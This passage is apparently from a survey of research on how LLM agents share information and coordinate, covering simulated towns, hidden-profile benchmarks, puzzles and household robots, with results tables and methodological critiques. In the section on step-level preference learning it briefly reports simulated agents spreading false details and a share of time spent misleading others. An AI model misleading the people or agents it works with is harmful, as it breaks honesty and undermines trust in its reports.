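In the largest simulation that Altera analysed, Ahn and colleagues put 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, among 500 agents. They counted an agent as a direct convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. But an agent that says "Pastafarian" may be asking what the word means, and the count doesn't show whether the religion changed what any agent did.

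In *Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the information itself. They took five character profiles from Smallville, ran the agents on GPT-4o mini for ten rounds, and let them message one another. An agent could also invent a new member of the group, such as a police officer, and message it.

The researchers combined four kinds of news with three ways of releasing it, giving 12 settings. The news was gossip about other people, a public policy, a legal case or something the agents had a stake in, such as a funding scheme. The researchers gave it to all five agents at once, to only one of them, or to one more agent each round until all five had it.

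Gossip had the largest gap between the share of agents who knew the news and the share who passed it on. Fewer agents passed news on when the researchers told them one at a time than when they told everyone at once. Of the newcomers who received something close to the original news, 87.5% received news the agents had a stake in, 12.5% received the public policy, and none received gossip or the legal case.

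Unlike Smallville, this experiment manipulated information, but its agents had no joint task, so it can't show whether wider spread helped them coordinate. Zhang and colleagues also counted a message as passing on the news if software rated it more than 80% similar to the original. A message that changed the time of a meeting from three to five o'clock might pass this test, while a short, accurate summary might fail it. Each invented newcomer also enlarges the group, so the share of informed agents can fall even if nobody forgets the news.

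Early trials showed another problem, which was that agents repeated themselves. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, an agent's actions in consecutive rounds had an average similarity of 0.80. Zhang and colleagues thought that the agents had trouble picking out what mattered from a long list of messages, so they added a program that scores each one:

- A message gains a point if the receiver likes or dislikes the sender, and loses one if they are strangers.
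- The most complex message of the round gains a point, and so does one that adds variety to the same sender's earlier messages.
- A message from the agent that the receiver has contacted most often also gains a point.

Messages from other senders can lose points at the later steps. The prompt includes the scores and an instruction to give more attention to high-scoring messages.

With this program, the average similarity fell to 0.57. The agents repeated themselves less, but random remarks would also have lowered the figure. The scoring could make coordination worse, because a friend's daily chatter can outrank a stranger's warning about a fire. Receiving many messages also doesn't guarantee variety. In one simulation, an agent received ten messages with an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, so most of them contained little new information.

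### Better hosts and guests

Perhaps the agents in these towns were bad at using conversation. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use it better. Each simulated event has four to eight agents. The host knows nearly everything about the event, while the guests know only part of it and have to find out the rest.

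Human annotators controlled two or three agents in each of 30 events. Whenever an agent had to plan, speak, act or rate a memory, GPT-4o suggested three options, and the annotator chose one or wrote a better one. This produced 57,239 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected option. The researchers trained three small open models first to imitate the preferred options, then to favor them over the rejected ones. They tested the models on ten new events, each lasting three simulated days.

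In one event, an agent named Isabella is supposed to host a coffee tasting at 3 p.m. Before training, she invites nobody, another agent spreads false details, and no one comes. After training, she invites people, they tell others, and most of the guests turn up.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, also spent its time differently across the new events:

| Activity | Before training | After training |
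|---|---|---|
| Coordinating the event | 8% | 36% |
| Taking part in it | 2% | 13% |
| Idle or off-task | 31% | 22% |
| Misleading others | 8% | 2% |

Two other language models rated the results on a five-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B's score for fulfilling its role rose from 2.28 to 3.08, compared with 3.25 for human-controlled agents. Most of the improvement came from imitating preferred options.

The guests started with no more information than before, so some failures in simulated towns come from poor decisions rather than limits on the information agents can access. The training also helps locate those failures. Annotators agreed with GPT-4o's top-choice rating of a memory's importance only 29% of the time, slightly less than random choice among the three options would achieve. Yet when Gao and colleagues improved only these ratings, the gains were small and inconsistent, so an agent that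 remembers the right facts may still fail to invite anyone.

The human choices may have been influenced by information that the agents lacked. Each annotator controlled several agents and could inspect others, although annotators were told to judge each decision only by what that agent had seen. Someone who had just read the host's goal might find it hard to ignore when choosing a guest's question. This is a milder form of the problem with omniscient simulation, where one author knows every character's secrets.

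Gao and colleagues also didn't run a version in which the guests started with all the details, or one in which a central organiser told them where to go. Their hosts know the plan, as a central organiser would, but they can't read the guests' memories or give them orders. The improvement from training therefore doesn't show how much the remaining boundaries between agents hinder coordination.

### Agreement without a message

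Residents may also seem to coordinate because they run on the same model. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station, and two copies of a model are even more likely to pick the same place.

Park and colleagues searched the memory streams and confirmed that residents had learned of the party from one another, but this doesn't fully rule out other explanations for attendance. Hobbs Cafe was already a popular place for lunch, and the researchers don't report how many residents were usually there, so some of the five guests might have come without an invitation. Sam Moore's candidacy for mayor is a clearer test of communication because nothing in a model's training would suggest it, but residents didn't have to act on that news.

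Shared training can also produce false agreement. Yuriko, another Smallville resident, said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a book by an eighteenth-century economist with the same name. Other residents could easily make the same mistake without ever talking to her.

Similar habits are a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. In the Minecraft village, agents without profiles of their peers had the same model, personality and goal, and chose similar jobs. The two robots with parcels have the same difficulty when both parcels are heavy and the robots must take different routes.

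Even so, the villagers' shared training may have helped them divide the work once they had those profiles, because their models had learned from human writing about villages, including what farmers and guards do. Ahn and colleagues accept that such agents can't show how a society would invent its institutions from nothing. Smallville and *Project Sid* each used models from a single company, and *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) found that towns with identical starting conditions developed very differently when the models changed.

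### A supper with a random address

A better experiment would give a town a task that residents can't solve by guessing. Suppose 24 residents have to hold a communal supper at a place and time that the researchers draw at random, such as the pharmacy at 4:20 pm. The supper needs eight dishes, three of each. Each resident has ingredients for only some of them, and only that resident knows which. At the start, only the host knows the place, the time and the menu. The score is the number of residents who arrive on time with a dish that the supper still needs.

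The researchers would run the same town in five ways:

| Version | Information residents receive | Who chooses the dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Only what they see | Each resident |
| Conversation | What others tell them | Each resident |
| Notice board | Place, time, menu and dishes already promised | Each resident |
| Open records | The notice board and everyone's ingredients | Each resident |
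| Central organiser | An individual order | An organiser that reads all the records |

The silent version would show how often residents succeed by luck or shared habits. Running every version with copies of one model, and again with a mixture of models, would show how much the residents' success depends on those habits. All versions should have the same budget for model calls, so that the one with an organiser doesn't do better just by using more computation. The software would record whether each resident heard about the supper, whether that information was in the prompt when the resident made a plan, and whether the resident then went.

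One run of each version would not be enough, because a single missed conversation early on can leave half the town uninformed. If the number of useful guests varied by about three from run to run, seven runs of each would usually be enough to detect a difference of five. At Smallville's rates, we would expect a difference of that size, with five guests from conversation and ten from a notice board. If the central organiser did better than the notice board but no better than open records, the gain would come from sharing the lists of ingredients, and the residents could do without the organiser.

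## Whether agents tell one another what matters

News in a simulated town can fail to spread because residents never meet or have other plans. A small team with one goal and an open channel has neither problem. Supporters of letting each agent decide for itself expect team members to share all the information needed for a decision, since they can tell everyone anything. Supporters of central control expect them to leave out important facts, because an agent can't tell from its own records which facts its partners lack.

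### Three votes for the wrong option

Suppose three agents have to choose between options A and B, and the better option is the one with more merits. Option A has three merits, which all three agents know. Option B has six, but each agent knows only two, and no two agents know the same ones. Each agent favours A by 3 to 2, but if they pooled what they know, they would favour B by 6 to 3. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a group decision in which members can find the right answer only by combining facts that each holds alone.

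A vote doesn't help, because all three agents vote for A. Adding up their counts of 3 to 2 doesn't help either, because the total includes each of A's merits three times and comes to 9 to 6 for A. The agents have to exchange the merits themselves. An agent that hears one new merit of B has a tie, and it needs a second one to prefer B.

Ordinary conversation favours facts that everyone already knows. If each agent mentions one of its five facts at random, any given merit of A has a 49% chance of coming up because three agents know it, compared with 20% for a merit of B, which only one agent knows. Agents that argue for the option they currently prefer will mention only A's merits and become more confident in the wrong answer. Stasser and Titus introduced this kind of problem, called a hidden profile, in 1985. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, write that human groups in hidden-profile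 studies discussed shared facts much more than unique ones and often missed the right answer.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, calculate how much a team can lose by exchanging opinions instead of facts. In their example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has observed. Exchanging these probabilities reveals nothing, while exchanging the connector types settles the question. Chu and Shen define the loss as

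$$\Delta = H(Y \mid S, P) - H(Y \mid S, U),$$

where $Y$ is the right answer, $S$ is what all the agents know, $P$ is the list of their probabilities, $U$ is everything they privately observed, and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains. For the connectors, one bit of uncertainty remains after the agents exchange probabilities and none after they exchange facts, so the loss is one bit.

Chu and Shen also tested two Qwen3.5 models on orders with several specifications. The team got 44 of 60 cases right when software combined the agents' probabilities and all 60 when a model read the facts. Both models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from the form of the message.

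### Sixty-five hidden profiles

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language-model agents. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 57 in which agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own share, before any discussion. They designed three more tasks themselves and adapted five from studies of people.

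In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
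- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill remains, because it also has a driveway. No leader alone can rule out the bridge or the tunnel.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. The agents took turns writing one or two sentences that everyone could read, and then they voted. Their prompts didn't mention that other agents might have different facts. After discussion, agents that each had only some of the facts chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

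Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest after discussion, at 67%, which was 31 percentage points below its score when it had all the facts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap was 75 points. A model's skill at solving the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well its agents did together.

People also find these tasks hard. Li and colleagues gave three of them to groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes. The participants chose correctly 39% of the time when the information was divided and 60% when everyone had all of it. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23% and 73%, so dividing the information lowered the model's accuracy more than people's.

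### Combining facts and bringing them up

A group may fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts or because nobody combines them correctly. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues had software add all of an agent's facts to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised accuracy from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so both models could combine the facts once they had them.

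Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know but haven't yet said. Agents in weak groups quickly agreed on the option that the shared facts favoured, while those in strong groups pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in newer models helping simulated users who held mistaken beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored 13 points higher on average when its prompt told it to infer the user's beliefs and use them. The model could evidently reason about another party's beliefs, but did so less reliably when it wasn't asked to.

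Li and colleagues tried several other remedies. The table gives GPT-4.1's results.

| Change to the discussion | Tasks | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (15 rounds) | 3 | 23% |
| 20 rounds | 3 | 13% |
| Tell agents that their information differs | 3 | 37% |
| Tell agents to share everything | 3 | 47% |
| Have one of the four agents argue against the others | 3 | 49% |
| None | 18 | 4% |
| Add a secretary that summarises each round | 18 | 24% |
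| Exchange facts, then decide | 18 | 80% |
| Have software post every fact | 18 | 93% |

In the exchange-then-decide method, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option may be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. This method also raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 17% to 73%. A dissenter helped GPT-4.1 but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 89% to 31% on the three tasks.

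The gains on the 18 tasks may be unusually large. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% across the whole benchmark but only 17% on these tasks before the changes, so it had more room to improve. The drop after 20 rounds could be chance. Accuracy also fell from 51% with three agents to 2% with seven, but each group size had only a handful of tasks, and the two sizes had different tasks.

The secretary's poor result with GPT-4.1 raises the question of what a group's shared notes should keep. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found that neither keeping rare facts nor keeping relevant facts is a safe default. The result depended on the balance of evidence the notes left between the options. They also warn against counting repeated statements of a fact as extra evidence for it when the agents' sources are not independent. In the example with options A and B, that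 mistake turns a 6 to 3 lead for B into a 9 to 6 lead for A.

### Two agents with blanks to fill

Strong models had no trouble sharing information in *AsymPuzl*. Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025) gave two agents, Alice and Bob, different views of a row of coloured shapes. Alice sees each shape's position but not its colour, and Bob sees its colour but not its position. If Alice writes that the circle is first and Bob writes that it is red, both can fill in the first place. Each agent may revise its answer every turn, for up to ten turns in a five-piece puzzle.

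GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 puzzles at each size, from three to 20 pieces, usually in two turns, by sending their partner everything they had. Older models did worse. On puzzles of five pieces without feedback, Claude 3.5 solved 67%, the open model OSS-120B 53% and GPT-4o 43%. GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2-11B solved none and tended to ignore their partner's messages.

Feedback often helped the middling models. OSS-120B reached 100% when the program showed each agent which of its own positions were wrong. But detailed feedback about both agents lowered Claude 3.5's score to 37%, perhaps because Alice learned which of Bob's positions were wrong but couldn't see his answer.

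AsymPuzl and HiddenBench differ in at least four ways:

- **Number of agents.** AsymPuzl has two, while most HiddenBench tasks have four. But even groups of three reached only 51% in HiddenBench, so a larger group can't be the whole explanation.
- **Visible gaps.** Alice's view has a blank where each colour should be, so she knows what to ask for. A village leader's list of facts looks complete. Telling GPT-4.1's agents that their information differed raised accuracy only from 23% to 37%, but such a warning is much vaguer than a blank labelled "colour".
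- **Misleading shared facts.** Alice's own view leaves the colours open. The leaders' shared facts point to a wrong answer, so an agent can feel ready to decide before it has heard anything new.
- **Length of messages.** Alice can send her entire view at once. HiddenBench asks agents to keep to one or two sentences, which makes them choose among about eight facts.

GPT-5's results differed greatly between the two experiments. The minimal reasoning setting in one of the HiddenBench runs may explain part of the difference, but a set-up with labelled blanks and no misleading facts clearly makes sharing much easier. The iAgents system provides a similar aid by having each agent list the facts it still needs and mark them as unknown.

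### Asking, telling and keeping silent

Agents that share freely may send their partners many facts the partners don't need. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this with a tabletop version of Einstein puzzles, a kind of logic puzzle. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and have to put objects into the right bins. Each knows only some of the rules, such as "the bear and the car go in the same row", and can reach only part of the table. Depending on the version of the game, an agent can use its turn to move an object, share a rule or ask for one.

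The researchers trained small Llama and Qwen models on sample solutions and tested them on 300 new games. They also tried a checker, a program that rejects a proposed action if it breaks the game's rules, contradicts what the agent knows or repeats information. The table shows the share of games that Llama 3.1-8B solved.

| What agents may do | No written reasoning | Written reasoning | Written reasoning and checker |
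|---|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 27% | 59% | 89% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 34% | 57% | 83% |
| Share only | 26% | 37% | 65% |
| Neither | 85% | 38% | 54% |

Agents that could ask for information did better than agents that could only share it. Agents that could only share had to guess which facts their partners were missing, and 79% of the rules they sent were redundant. GPT-4o, which had no special training, solved 51% of the games when it could share and ask, and 80% with the checker.

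Chu and Shen found the same advantage in a lookup task. One agent had an error code, and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. With a limit of 64 tokens (short pieces of text), the agents got 74 of 100 cases right when the manual's holder sent entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the holder received the code first. The advantage disappeared when a compact notation let the whole manual fit into one message.

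An agent that receives all the information can still make mistakes when reading it. When a message had 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B found the right one in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it was allowed to reason for longer.

Peng and colleagues attribute the surprising 85% for silent agents in the table to trial and error and to move patterns that the Llama models had memorised in training. With the checker, silent agents running on the older Llama 3-8B solved 98% of games, more than any pair that talked. Guessing works in this game because a wrong placement wastes only a move, whereas the village leaders in HiddenBench get only one final vote.

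Peng and colleagues then had 30 people play with the trained agents. Teams succeeded in 92.2% of games with an agent that could share and ask, and in 91.1% with a silent one, and both took about 19 steps. But the silent agent had nearly twice as many rejected placements (3.6 per game, compared with 1.9), and people found it more confusing. They kept sending it messages even though it never answered.

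Even when agents do talk, a right answer can hide missing facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided medical and disaster information among agents and tested both their answers and the record they assembled. Even when every fact was reliable, dividing the facts made the record about 34% worse but lowered success at answering the question by only 7% to 12%. Agents can answer many questions without the missing facts, but a later question might depend on them.

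### Three directors and one builder

In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), agents have to give instructions as well as share facts. Three "directors" each have a private view of one wall of a target structure made of 21 to 25 coloured blocks. A builder sees only the current board and the directors' latest messages. In each of 20 turns, one to three directors speak, and the builder can then place or remove one block or ask for clarification.

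The builder was GPT-4o-mini in every game. The program checked moves against the target and gave the builder up to five of them, so that a poor builder would not spoil the test of the directors. Progress scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the structure matches the target.

The seven proprietary director models averaged 0.387, and the eight open ones averaged 0.525. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.675, but the small Mistral-7B came second at 0.631. GPT-4o scored 0.588, GPT-4.1-mini 0.312 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.285.

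The proprietary models nevertheless wrote better messages, according to automatic grading by GPT-4o-mini. They were better at identifying missing blocks and adding information the other directors lacked. Nath and colleagues attribute the poor results to "correction spirals", in which directors keep asking for blocks to be removed, even early in the game when there is little to correct. A director that concentrates on what only it can see tends to find more to object to, and three such directors can use up the 20 turns undoing one another's work.

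This explanation is tentative because it is based on correlations across 15 models. The pre-checked moves also make the scores hard to interpret. A builder that ignored the directors and placed a block from the list every turn might have made good progress, and vague directors may have scored well because they interfered less. A run with silent directors would show how much the messages helped.

### Separating the facts from the discussion

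An agent that receives all the facts usually decides alone, while agents with divided facts discuss them. Comparing the two therefore mixes the harm of dividing information with any benefit of discussion. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) separates these effects by adding a third arrangement, in which agents have all the facts and also discuss them.

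The 180 tasks are of three kinds. In the first, two agents design a menu from numerical data about ingredients and guests' tastes. The second is the same, except that some of the information is given as verbal descriptions. In the third, a leader and two workers divide up jobs that require private and shared resources. Scores are percentages of the best possible result, and an infeasible plan scores zero. The table shows results for four of the seven models, without calculation tools. In each cell, the first figure is for agents who each have some of the facts and discuss them, and the second is for one agent with all the facts.

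| Model | Menu, numbers | Menu, descriptions | Dividing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 / 97 | 56 / 91 | 80 / 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 53 / 80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92 / 96 | 65 / 76 | 60 / 59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 / 95 | 28 / 85 | 50 / 41 |

GPT-5.1 lost almost nothing on the numerical menus. Before making a proposal, each agent in this system estimates the whole state of the kitchen from its own data and the conversation. Like Alice's blanks, this may help by making the agent fill in the quantities it doesn't have. Verbal descriptions of guests' tastes are harder to pool, and 40% of GPT-5.1's menus in those tasks were infeasible.

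GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better at dividing jobs when the facts were divided, but the third arrangement, which combined all the facts with a discussion, shows that dividing the facts still did harm. GLM-4.7 scored 80 in that arrangement, so discussion raised its score by about 21 points and dividing the facts lowered it by about 19. The two effects almost cancelled out. GPT-5.1 scored 96 in the same arrangement, so dividing the facts lowered its score by 15 points and discussion raised it by only four.

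Wang and colleagues turned off the models' internal reasoning to make the comparison fair. With reasoning on, a single agent might catch more of its own mistakes and benefit less from discussion.

### A chair for the discussion

If agents don't bring up the right facts themselves, a program can choose who speaks next and what that agent should talk about. Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues published in August 2026, works this way. Its controller sees the public discussion and each agent's current probabilities for the possible answers, but none of their private facts. At each turn, it goes through the following steps:

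1. It measures how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence.
2. It proposes one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, supply an unshared fact, or let a quiet agent contribute its evidence.
3. It tries the requests on copies of the discussion. If its proposal does much worse than the best alternative, it switches to that alternative.
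4. It sends a challenge or a clarification to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other two requests to the agent that has spoken least.

In each round, the controller's proposal is guaranteed to be within a certain margin of the best available request, with a probability that the designer chooses. But the guarantee applies to a score for the state of the discussion, and a discussion with a good score can still end in a wrong answer.

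Babu and colleagues tested 12 models on HiddenBench. Agents that spoke in a fixed order averaged 26%, compared with 83% under the best controller, which uses simple fixed rules. Agents given all the facts without any discussion averaged about 70%. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 100% with the controller and 95% with all the facts, but 43% when agents spoke in a fixed order, so the HiddenBench failure persisted in a model from 2026.

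The comparison may be slightly uneven, because the controllers seem to have faced only 45 of the 65 tasks. Their scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the other scores match a test of all 65. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 43% with a fixed order corresponds to 28 tasks. Even if all 28 were among the 45, it would have scored only 62% on those, so the controller clearly helped. But the three tasks it failed when given all the facts could all have been among the 20 missing ones, so the results don't show that this model did better with the controller than with all the facts.

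Consilience also uses much more computation. With four agents, trying four requests takes at least 20 model calls per turn, because each trial needs one message and four new sets of probabilities. And a request for an unshared fact reveals to agents that unshared facts exist, which HiddenBench's usual prompts don't. Removing the kind of request that brings in quiet agents lowered accuracy more than removing any other single kind. A rule that gives every agent a turn to state what nobody else has mentioned might achieve much of the gain with far less computation.

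Consilience is a limited form of central control. Its controller directs the conversation, but each agent decides what to reveal and how to vote. An engineer could therefore add such a controller to a team whose members are not allowed to read one another's records.

### Messages that may not arrive

In all these experiments, every message arrives. Real radios sometimes lose messages, and better conversation cannot fully solve that problem. Suppose two robots that can't see each other have to lift a wardrobe at the same moment, and it will tip over if only one lifts. Robot 1 sends "lift at noon", but the message may get lost, and so may any confirmation from robot 2.

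Each message that arrives adds one more layer of "knows that the other knows". Common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so no finite exchange over an unreliable channel can create it. Computer scientists call this the coordinated-attack problem, after a version with two generals who must attack together. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) credits Jim Gray with formalising it in 1978 and describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Halpern and Moses were the first to analyse it with a logic of common knowledge, in 1990, according to *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026).

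The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose a set of rules guarantees that the robots lift together or not at all, and suppose they lift after a certain exchange of messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it lifts either way. To keep the guarantee, the receiver must also lift even if the message is lost, so the robots would still lift together without it. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on until none are left. Any rules with this guarantee therefore either make the robots lift even if no message arrives or never let them lift.

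In practice, robots rarely need a guarantee. If the radio loses one message in ten, independently each time, and robot 1 sends three copies, robot 2 will miss all three about once in a thousand attempts. Robot 1 can simply lift at noon, which is worthwhile if the harm from tipping the wardrobe is less than 999 times the benefit of a successful lift.

The limit matters when acting alone would be disastrous, when the robots have a deadline, or when one fault, such as a dead radio, can destroy every copy of a message. Engineers can then make a failed attempt less harmful. For example, each robot could lift its end of the wardrobe by a centimetre and put it down again if the other end stays on the floor.

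Language-model agents can coordinate well without common knowledge. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites an experiment in which one-word announcements raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating but lose out if they cooperate alone. In the paper's own tests, hiding some of the messages reduced cooperation only when the agents knew that messages were hidden, so doubt about what the others had heard did more harm than the missing messages.

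In HiddenBench, every agent could read the whole discussion, so lost messages can't explain the failures. Agents often fail to send the message at all. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) found in *AgentsNet* that some agents settled on a strategy and followed it without telling their neighbours. A model can also ignore a message that the software has delivered.

### More facts than anyone can send

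Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in these experiments. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 followed Claude 4.0 and Sonnet 4.6 the same month, and Gemini 4 Argon followed the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models in October (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro dates from April, according to *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026). Babu and colleagues also tested the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has had a successor, V4.1 Flash, since September (*RealCLI*, 2026). Scores for the newest models on HiddenBench would show whether they now ask for missing facts unprompted.

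To find out why AsymPuzl and HiddenBench gave such different results, researchers could write one set of tasks and change one feature at a time. They could compare two agents with four, or shared facts that favour a wrong option with shared facts that favour none. The prompts could leave out any mention of missing information, include a general warning, or list the missing items by name. The hidden-profile task in *CollabSim* (2026) already includes a general warning that other participants may have information the agent lacks.

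This makes 12 versions. Each would need about 150 tasks to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 75%, so the 65 tasks in HiddenBench are too few. The software should log which facts reach each agent, and agents running the same model should also discuss the tasks when each has all the facts. If a list of missing items closes most of the gap between agents with partial facts and agents with all of them, engineers can leave decisions to the agents and put such lists in their prompts. If agents still omit decisive facts, it would be safer for software to post the facts for them.

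Posting everything is easy in HiddenBench because an agent usually has only one private fact. A harder test would give each agent 300 facts and let it send 20. An agent that chose at random would send any given fact one time in 15, and software that posted the first 20 would do no better. A central controller would need a larger channel to receive all the facts, and its model would then have to find the few that mattered among more than a thousand. The test should therefore compare three arrangements under the same total limit on messages and computation: agents that choose what to send, agents that answer one another's questions, and a controller that reads as much as the limit allows.

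## Whether robots gain more from talking, watching or predicting

The agents in HiddenBench had to talk to learn what their partners knew. A robot that shares a house with another robot can also watch its partner carry a cup to the sink, or work out from the task what its partner will probably do next. Both are forms of partner modelling, which means representing what another agent knows, intends or will do next.

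People who want robots to pool information expect talking to help most, because a message can tell a robot about a room it has never entered. Those who prefer that each robot decide separately hope that watching and predicting will be enough, since neither interrupts the partner's work.

### An agent that can keep quiet

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, describe CoELA, the agent that later served as a comparison for LLaMAR. It has five modules:

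- **Perception** turns camera images into a map of nearby objects.
- **Memory** stores the map, the progress of the task, the partner's last known state, and past actions and messages.
- **Communication** has a language model draft the most useful message the agent could send.
- **Planning** has a language model choose between sending this draft and taking one of the available physical actions.
- **Execution** turns the choice into movements.

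Sending a message takes time that the agent could spend working, so the planner has a reason to keep quiet.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoELA in two simulated environments. In TDW-MAT, two agents carry food or household items to a goal, and can use containers to move several at once. In C-WAH, they do chores such as setting a table. With GPT-4, two CoELA agents delivered 71% of the items in TDW-MAT, while two rule-based planners delivered 61% and one delivered 43%. In C-WAH, the CoELA agents finished in 57 steps on average, while two copies of an older search-based planner took 75 and one took 111. The paper's headline improvement of more than 40% compares two agents with one. When both teams had two agents in C-WAH, CoELA took 24% fewer steps.

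Messages contributed little to these gains. When Zhang and colleagues switched them off between two CoELA agents, performance did not drop significantly, whereas removing the memory module nearly doubled the number of steps. They attributed this to the time messages took and to GPT-4 often misjudging what information its partner needed. In one case, Alice told Bob to put an object into a container while he was already doing so.

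Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, tried to make agents more selective. Their program, PCE, has a language model list the assumptions behind each possible action, such as "the cupcake is in the living room". It then gives each action a score:

$$U = L\,G - \lambda C .$$

$L$ is the probability that the assumptions are true, $G$ is how much the action would help if they were, and $C$ is the distance or message length the action requires. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much $C$ counts against the action. The language model estimates $L$ and $G$.

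Suppose a robot needs a cupcake, $\lambda$ is 1, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that its partner has seen one. An answer would be worth 0.8 and asking carries a penalty of 0.1, so asking scores 0.30. Searching the living room has a 60% chance of success, which would be worth 0.9, but it carries a penalty of 0.3, so it scores 0.24. The robot should ask. If the chance that its partner has seen a cupcake were 30%, asking would score 0.14 and the robot should search instead. The rule resembles STEAM's, except that a language model estimates the probabilities.

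With GPT-4o mini, PCE finished the C-WAH tasks in 42.8 steps and sent 1.7 messages per task, while CoELA took 60.4 steps and sent 9.9. But a version of PCE that never sent messages took only 45.4 steps, so most of its lead over CoELA didn't come from talking. A version without the scoring took 47.3 steps, so the scoring doesn't explain most of the lead either. One possible cause is that Seo and colleagues give PCE's planner each object's distance from the robot and from the place where the robot last saw its partner, while CoELA's planner doesn't use distances.

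Talking matters more when the partner is a person. Eight people who worked with CoELA rated their trust in it at an average of 6.3 out of 7 when it could talk and 4.7 when it couldn't, and they finished faster when it could. In Seo and colleagues' study, twelve people needed 72 steps with the selective agent, 76 with a silent one and 114 with one that sent a message before every physical action. They complained that the talkative agent kept interrupting them and that they couldn't tell what the silent one was doing.

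### Less conflict, fewer finished tasks

In CoELA's tests, messages between agents neither helped nor hurt much. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür got a worse result in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, where a robot and a humanoid keep private graphs of the PARTNR household. The study compared silent agents with agents that could send either *costed* messages, which replace a physical action, or *free* messages, which accompany a physical action and go straight into the partner's next prompt.

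They also measured how often the agents conflicted. The conflict rate is the share of simultaneous decisions, where both planners choose a new action at the same time, in which they choose the same action with the same target, such as picking up the same cup. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Messages | Tasks completed | Average share of each task done | Conflict rate | Messages per task |
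|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Costed | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Costed, with encouragement to talk | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free, with encouragement to talk | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

When each message carried a penalty, talking almost eliminated conflict, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Removing the penalty more than tripled the number of messages and lowered the success rate further. Talking with the penalty in place also lowered success by 37 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 with Mistral Large. The 5-point drop would be only four tasks out of 80, which could easily be chance.

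The number of tasks is uncertain. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say that the table covers 80 tasks, but none of the success rates corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 80. All five would fit 51 tasks, with 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes. The time limit is also unclear, because the paper gives 10,000 simulator steps per task and the conference poster gives 2,000, although one of the printed examples lasted 6,869 steps. These discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the exact size of the result, though they don't reverse it.

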